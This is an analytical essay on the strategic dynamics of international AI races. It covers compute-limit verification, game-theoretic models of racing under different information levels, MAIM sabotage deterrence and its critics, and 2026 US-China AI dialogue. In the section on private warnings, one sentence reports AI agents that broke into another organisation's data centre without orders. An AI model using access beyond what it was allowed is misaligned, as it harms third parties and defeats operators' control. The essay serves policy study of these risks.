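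The size that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that.

| Limit on training | Time for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s | Time for one with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 29 days |

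The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 chips could break that limit in a month, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been legal under it. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capability, which makes cheating easier to hide.

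A ban on certain kinds of research would be even harder to check, because the researchers might need only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests relying on methods that intelligence agencies have used against secret weapons programmes, such as interviews, informers and intercepted messages. It also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project to see which scientists accept.

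## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

Although fear of an unseen rival is a reason to hurry, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argued in *Racing to the Precipice* that an AI race can be more dangerous when each side can see how far the other has got. In their model of a race to build the first powerful AI, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

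### Three levels of knowledge

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

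A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At full enmity (*e* = 1), losing is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have full enmity, µ is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/2. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains *sd*/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds a risk *d* of disaster, for an expected loss of *d*/2. The gain is smaller than the loss whenever *s* is below 1, so both teams take full precautions.

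If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x* − *s* when its rival sets *s* to half the rival's own capability. The team's expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *x*. Stronger teams are therefore more careful than weaker ones.

If both capabilities are public, safety choices depend on the leader's advantage, Δ. At full enmity the laggard gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop every precaution if that could win it the race. The leader can rule out such a win only by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ. At a lower enmity, *e*, the laggard gets something from the leader's success and gives up sooner, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e*.

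| What each team knows | Safety of the winner, up to 1 | Disaster risk if *e* = 1 and µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | µ/2*e* | 0 |
| Its own capability | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1/3 |
| Both capabilities | Δ/*e* | 5/12 |

These are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have. In a particular race, public knowledge can do a great deal of harm or good.

| Capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if each knows both |
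|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 5% | 0% |

In the first row, a team with a capability of 1.9 that can't see its rival's progress assumes it is probably well ahead and takes nearly full precautions. If it sees that the rival is at 1.8, it has to drop almost all of them to stay in front. With these numbers, three quarters of races are close enough for the leader to cut its precautions.

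The zero in the first table is of limited use to a government deciding what to keep secret, because a government can hide its progress from a rival but can hardly choose not to know it. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The relevant comparison for a government is between one third and five twelfths, and that gap depends on the model's parameters. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they also know their rivals'. With five teams, full enmity and a µ of 2, the risk is about 67 per cent in both cases.

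### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, so in a close race even a tiny gain in speed can decide the outcome. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the model but used a contest function, which turns the two scores into odds. A state with score *k*₁ beats one with score *k*₂ with probability

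1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, both states have an equal chance of winning, and as *m* grows large, the model approaches the 2013 model. At full enmity, the function implies that two states that know they are exactly level each choose a safety of 2/*m*, or full safety if *m* is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk when both know they are level |
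|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 33% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |

When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and states that know they are equally capable quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability change more slowly, because a weak one still expects to be behind and keeps taking risks. With public knowledge, some rivals also learn that they are far apart in capability and have little reason to compete. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

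That leaves a wide range in which openness is safer. When *m* is 6, a state that drops all its precautions has a more than 99 per cent chance of beating an equally capable state that keeps all of its own. But the crossing point was calculated from one set of numbers, and nobody knows how to measure *m* for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. In 2023 they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster since, so by their own reasoning the case for openness is weaker now than it was then.

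They also considered races in which both sides run dangerous tests, so the loser's precautions matter too. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own care, and the risk rises regardless of what the two sides know about each other. This is probably closer to AI, where several developers train and use powerful models at once.

### The German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as their main example of a race driven by ignorance of a rival's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he urged the government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government put speed first partly because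 it didn't know how far Germany had got.

Germany had achieved very little. It had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

Uncertainty about Germany's progress helps explain why the Manhattan Project began, but it explains less well why the project kept taking risks. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany had no bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first nuclear test took place two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan.

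The example also doesn't help to choose between the two models, because the United States was far ahead, and in both models rivals that far apart are safer if they know it. The first Soviet satellite, launched in 1957, is a better example of the opposite danger, since it showed Washington that the United States was close behind and prompted it to speed up. The missile gap is another case of ignorance causing hurry. But those two races mostly led governments to spend and build more, so they are weak evidence about whether governments take fewer precautions.

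### Looking weaker than you are

Neither model lets a state choose what to reveal, or lie about it. In the 2013 model, a laggard at full enmity would like to look weaker than it is. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.9 and the laggard's is 1.2. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety of 0.7 and can't lose. If the laggard convinces the leader that its capability is only 0.4, the leader takes full precautions, which lowers its score to 0.9. The laggard can then win with a safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

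A leader that expects this trick will ignore its rival's reassurances. Public knowledge in these models therefore requires proof, and it is hard to prove what an AI programme can do.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, each state chooses its precautions once, and the two states can't agree to be careful together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies backed the idea. A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too, which is different from knowing how capable they are.

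In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms could. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both may keep to the pace of safety research if each expects the other to race after seeing it go faster. But if new models stay hidden inside a firm for a while, that firm can exceed the pace and build a lead before its rival notices.

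The next table applies their formulas to invented numbers. A year at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 65 per cent, and a rival's year at full speed cuts them by about 36 per cent. Firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed.

| Rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest time models can stay hidden if both firms are to hold back |
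|---|---|
| 2% a year | They race even with no secrecy |
| 3% a year | 3 to 4 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | Nearly 4 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any length of time |

Secrecy does the most harm here when the danger is moderate. If the risk is very high, a firm holds back out of self-interest, even if its rival could cheat for years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the version with hidden models, racing is also an equilibrium, however short the delay.

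Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had found a case in which somewhat more openness makes things worse. In this model, a firm's capability grows for as long as it keeps racing, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be one that never stops. In one example, each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop, and racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster each year if the example's numbers are per year.

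If firms take more than about 28 months on average to notice that a rival has stopped, they may both stop at the outset, but they may also race until disaster. If they take between 7 and 28 months, they always race. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, because it would notice soon enough, but stopping first isn't worthwhile because its rival would take too long to notice. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help, but only between firms that trust each other very little.

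Governments might also pause without being able to watch each other closely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allows catastrophe to be worse than total defeat, whereas the 2013 model treats a disaster and a loss at full enmity as equally bad. If catastrophe is bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it isn't, states that are nearly level race, much as they do in the 2013 model. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain, but watching a rival more closely would not necessarily remove that uncertainty, because it is about the technology.

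### How people behave when they can see the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple AI race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

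The planned comparison found no significant difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. The opponent's previous move mattered more. In the fullest analyses, seeing an opponent choose the unsafe option raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by 80 to 90 per cent. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

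Every group could see the opponent's position, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made people more careful. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. Players responded strongly to an opponent's unsafe choices, which suggests that corner-cutting spreads when rivals can see it. This is a reason to show rivals a safety record only if it is good.

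### When the rival can attack

In these models, a state that learns it is far behind stops cutting corners on safety, but a real one might launch a preventive attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. It could promise not to use AI that way, but a government that planned to break the promise would make it too. The promise also won't restrain a government that expects to gain more than it loses by breaking it, and a later president may want different things.

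They find that a rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether such AI is possible, whether the United States will get it first, or whether the United States would misuse it. The promise then only has to reduce a limited fear. Some doubt about American progress may therefore help keep the peace, but the same doubt may lead a rival that already suspects the worst to attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence. If rivals can spy on the project, they may keep pace with it, and if they can't, they may attack it. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up can either raise or lower the shared risk. A moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only once it catches up with the leader. A very hostile one that is close behind uses unsafe technology to try to get ahead, so the risk falls if it catches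 up.

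## Threats to sabotage AI projects that rivals can only partly see

A government that expects to lose an AI race might try to sabotage the leading project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

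### The proposal

Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would have reason to act whether or not the state could control the superintelligence, because the state could use it to subdue all the others if it obeyed, and it might threaten everyone's survival if it didn't.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would start by spying, then interfere secretly with the project, then attack it openly with cyber weapons. The next step would be missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

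In their view this regime already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend. To keep it stable, each side should know what would provoke the other to take each step. States should build data centres far from cities and let rivals check what the chips are doing, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules. They should also agree not to fortify their projects, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. Companies should keep terrorists away from their secrets but not try to shut out the best foreign spies, since that would take years and make an attack more likely.

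Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but sabotage has to come before the feared AI exists, so the saboteur must judge an unfinished project from outside. Rivals can doubt that even a finished weapon exists. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the air, yet some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the Soviets had the bomb, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave such clear evidence.

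### Four obstacles to seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four weaknesses in the proposal. One is that chips and data centres are poor guides to capability, as DeepSeek-R1 showed that January.

Speed is another problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals having time to see the danger and still stop it. A sudden advance could make that time very short, and a government that knows this has less reason to wait for better evidence.

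Development is also spread over many places. Arnold counted at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites. He thought China had the easier task, because American companies had lax security, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches its own people. This may be the least serious of the four problems for now, since few developers have enough chips to work at the frontier.

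The last problem is that spying can itself provoke a rival. The information that best shows how close a developer is to superintelligence, such as its methods and test results, would also help a rival get there first, whereas an American satellite photograph of a Soviet silo did not help the United States build missiles. The target therefore can't tell whether a spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its work. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy and with false information that makes their progress look slower than it is.

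### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 5 per cent of rival AI projects are truly threatening. Warning signs appear in 80 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the numbers would be:

| | Warning signs | No warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 |

Of the 135 projects that raise an alarm, 95 (about 70 per cent) are harmless. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

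A government could know that most alarms are false and still act on them. If sabotage were sure to work, attacking after an alarm would make sense whenever defeat was more than about 3.4 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. A government that fears permanent defeat could easily think it is that bad. If it thought defeat was 100 times as bad, it would even attack projects that showed no warning signs, although only about 1 per cent of those are threatening.

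Its rival can work this out too. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Schelling's first model avoided this by assuming that both sides knew the basic risk of attack, but here each side would have to guess how worried the other was.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state. They reasoned that the state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

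Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and a failed attempt costs it 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, trying is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 100 − 110*p*,

so the state will try unless sabotage works more than 91 per cent of the time. Now suppose the state is considering a nuclear attack that would also gain it 100, and that retaliation would cost it 1,000. A 10 per cent chance of retaliation is then enough to stop it. Nuclear deterrence can tolerate a great deal of doubt because retaliation is so terrible. A threat that only takes away the prize has to be nearly certain to work.

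*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, gives reasons to doubt that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers can switch off machines before an attack spreads and go back to an earlier version of a model. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the work down. To do more than delay a rival, a state might have to threaten targets outside AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

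MIRI also found the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. But the threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to do that.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, added that a saboteur might be afraid to act. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide they would rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war. They might also doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, especially if they were only months behind or could steal the finished model.

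MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then detect a violation more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would have to give up much more, including some useful AI, and a government that won't accept limits on superintelligence is unlikely to accept limits on chips.

### The defence of MAIM

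In September 2025, Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that a small lead could quickly become a large one if AI systems took over designing their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They also doubted that governments would overlook the danger, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

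The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that seeking total dominance fits that description better, and that stopping it is self-defence. This answer is convincing if the target is seeking dominance, but in the example above, 70 per cent of the projects that raised an alarm were not doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, because governments could have thought of sabotage without reading a paper about it. But this doesn't show that the threat of sabotage makes the race safer, which depends on whether it brings the inspections and agreed limits they want or leads states to hide their projects.

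Some critics objected that MAIM lacks features of nuclear deterrence, such as certain retaliation and a known attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted the difference but said it didn't matter, because sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who is responsible. Elsewhere, though, they say that a state can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning works only if the victim knows that someone attacked it, and why. Training a model can go wrong for many ordinary reasons, so a developer might blame its own software and miss the warning, much as Soviet leaders could have missed the point of Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969.

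They answered the objection that a determined state would race anyway by arguing that MAIM would still be useful. The state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. If it fortified its project and refused to talk, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

The hardest criticism to answer concerned red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja proposed drawing one at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They expected this stage to last months or years before it produced superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. They also argued that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a severe enough cyberattack on vital services, and no rival has tried to find out how severe it would have to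 be.

A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows what it has done, but AI developers approach full automation gradually and may not know how close they are. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said AI had already begun to improve itself. If he is right, developers are already moving towards the line, and it isn't clear when a rival would say they had crossed it.

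Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), inspired by the Cold War, also aims to deter conflict through resilience. Under MAIM, states are meant to leave their AI projects open to attack, much as the 1972 treaty left cities open to missiles. Resilience is closer to putting missiles in submarines. A resilient state has less reason to panic, but any protection for a country's ordinary AI work might also protect a bid for dominance.

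### How the threat rewards hiding

A state that expects sabotage has good reason to conceal its projects, spread them over many sites or put them underground. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM and instead fortify its AI projects, make it hard for rivals to judge their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They admit this would be risky, but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines.

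Hiding a nuclear launcher does little to endanger a rival, but hiding an AI project protects what the rival fears. It also makes both the rival's alarms and their absence less reliable. Suppose the threatening projects in the earlier example become better hidden, so that only 40 per cent of them show warning signs. The share of alarms that are false then rises from 70 to 83 per cent, and the chance that a project with no warning signs is threatening rises from about 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

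Concealing a very large project would be expensive and slow. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. The expense and delay should discourage hiding for now, but will matter less if developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips or with chips spread across many sites.

Good security can also look like preparation for a bid for dominance, because measures that keep criminals away from a company's model also keep out foreign intelligence agencies. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Companies therefore have to stop thieves without convincing foreign governments that their countries are about to fall behind permanently, and it is hard to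 see how companies could aim for that level of security in practice.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison now looks weaker, because inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. An attack on an AI project could similarly make its models harder to track, and copies of a model are much easier to move than uranium.

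### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rivals could reduce these dangers by talking privately before they act. Hendrycks and colleagues want both governments to understand what would lead to sabotage, and the governments could explain this to each other without telling the public.

Official talks on AI were still at an early stage in late 2026. In September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round of a new dialogue, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as part of wider trade consultations. Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence",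 Trump's preferred name for the whole technology. That could cause confusion if either side ever needed to warn the other about superintelligence in the usual sense.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

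After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no military limits. In any case, the agreement would limit how armies use AI, not what companies build. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

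Unofficial meetings can explore ideas that governments aren't ready to discuss. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, leading Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls to slow down AI development but supported working with the United States on safety. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to focus on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gao was describing a kind of AI that worries people in both countries, though he was some way from agreeing with Hendrycks on a red line.

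### What a private warning would need

Bessent describes the incident channel as a way for each side to report serious trouble with its own models. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese data centre without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Beijing might think that Washington had begun to sabotage its projects. A prompt admission through the channel could prevent this dangerous mistake, especially if it came with records of what the agents had done, because a real saboteur could also claim that the break-in was an accident.

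Warning a rival to stop one of its own projects would be harder. The warning would have to describe an activity that both sides could recognise, such as letting AI systems run research without human approval, because a rival told only to stop building "dangerous AI" would not know which work to stop.

The sender would also have to show that it knew something. Quoting a rival's internal test results would be convincing, but the rival might then find the spy or fix the leak. A vaguer warning would protect the source but might sound like a bluff. By Trager's reasoning, even a vague warning could carry some information. It gives the rival a reason to hide its project better, and a government that was only slightly worried wouldn't want to risk that.

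Whoever received the warning would need the power to act on it. Khrushchev could order his own missiles out of Cuba. An American president who received a Chinese warning would have to persuade or compel a private company to stop, and officials might first have to ask the company what it was doing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. Each government would then at least know whom to call and how long the other usually takes to answer.

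Privacy would make it easier for a leader to give way, as Kurizaki's model predicts, because a company could pause a project without announcing why. But the other government would need to see that the project had paused, and the simplest proof would be to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off.

Suppose the sender of each warning could request such a check, and the check cleared 90 per cent of harmless projects and wrongly cleared 10 per cent of threatening ones. The 135 alarms in the original example would fall to about 45, and nearly four in five of those would be real. Private denials without a check would change very little, since the builders of a threatening project would also deny that it was a threat.

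The warned state also needs a reason to cooperate. It must believe that its rival will leave the project alone once the forbidden work stops, and won't use what the inspectors learn to plan an attack. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does would do better to move the project somewhere its rival can't find it.
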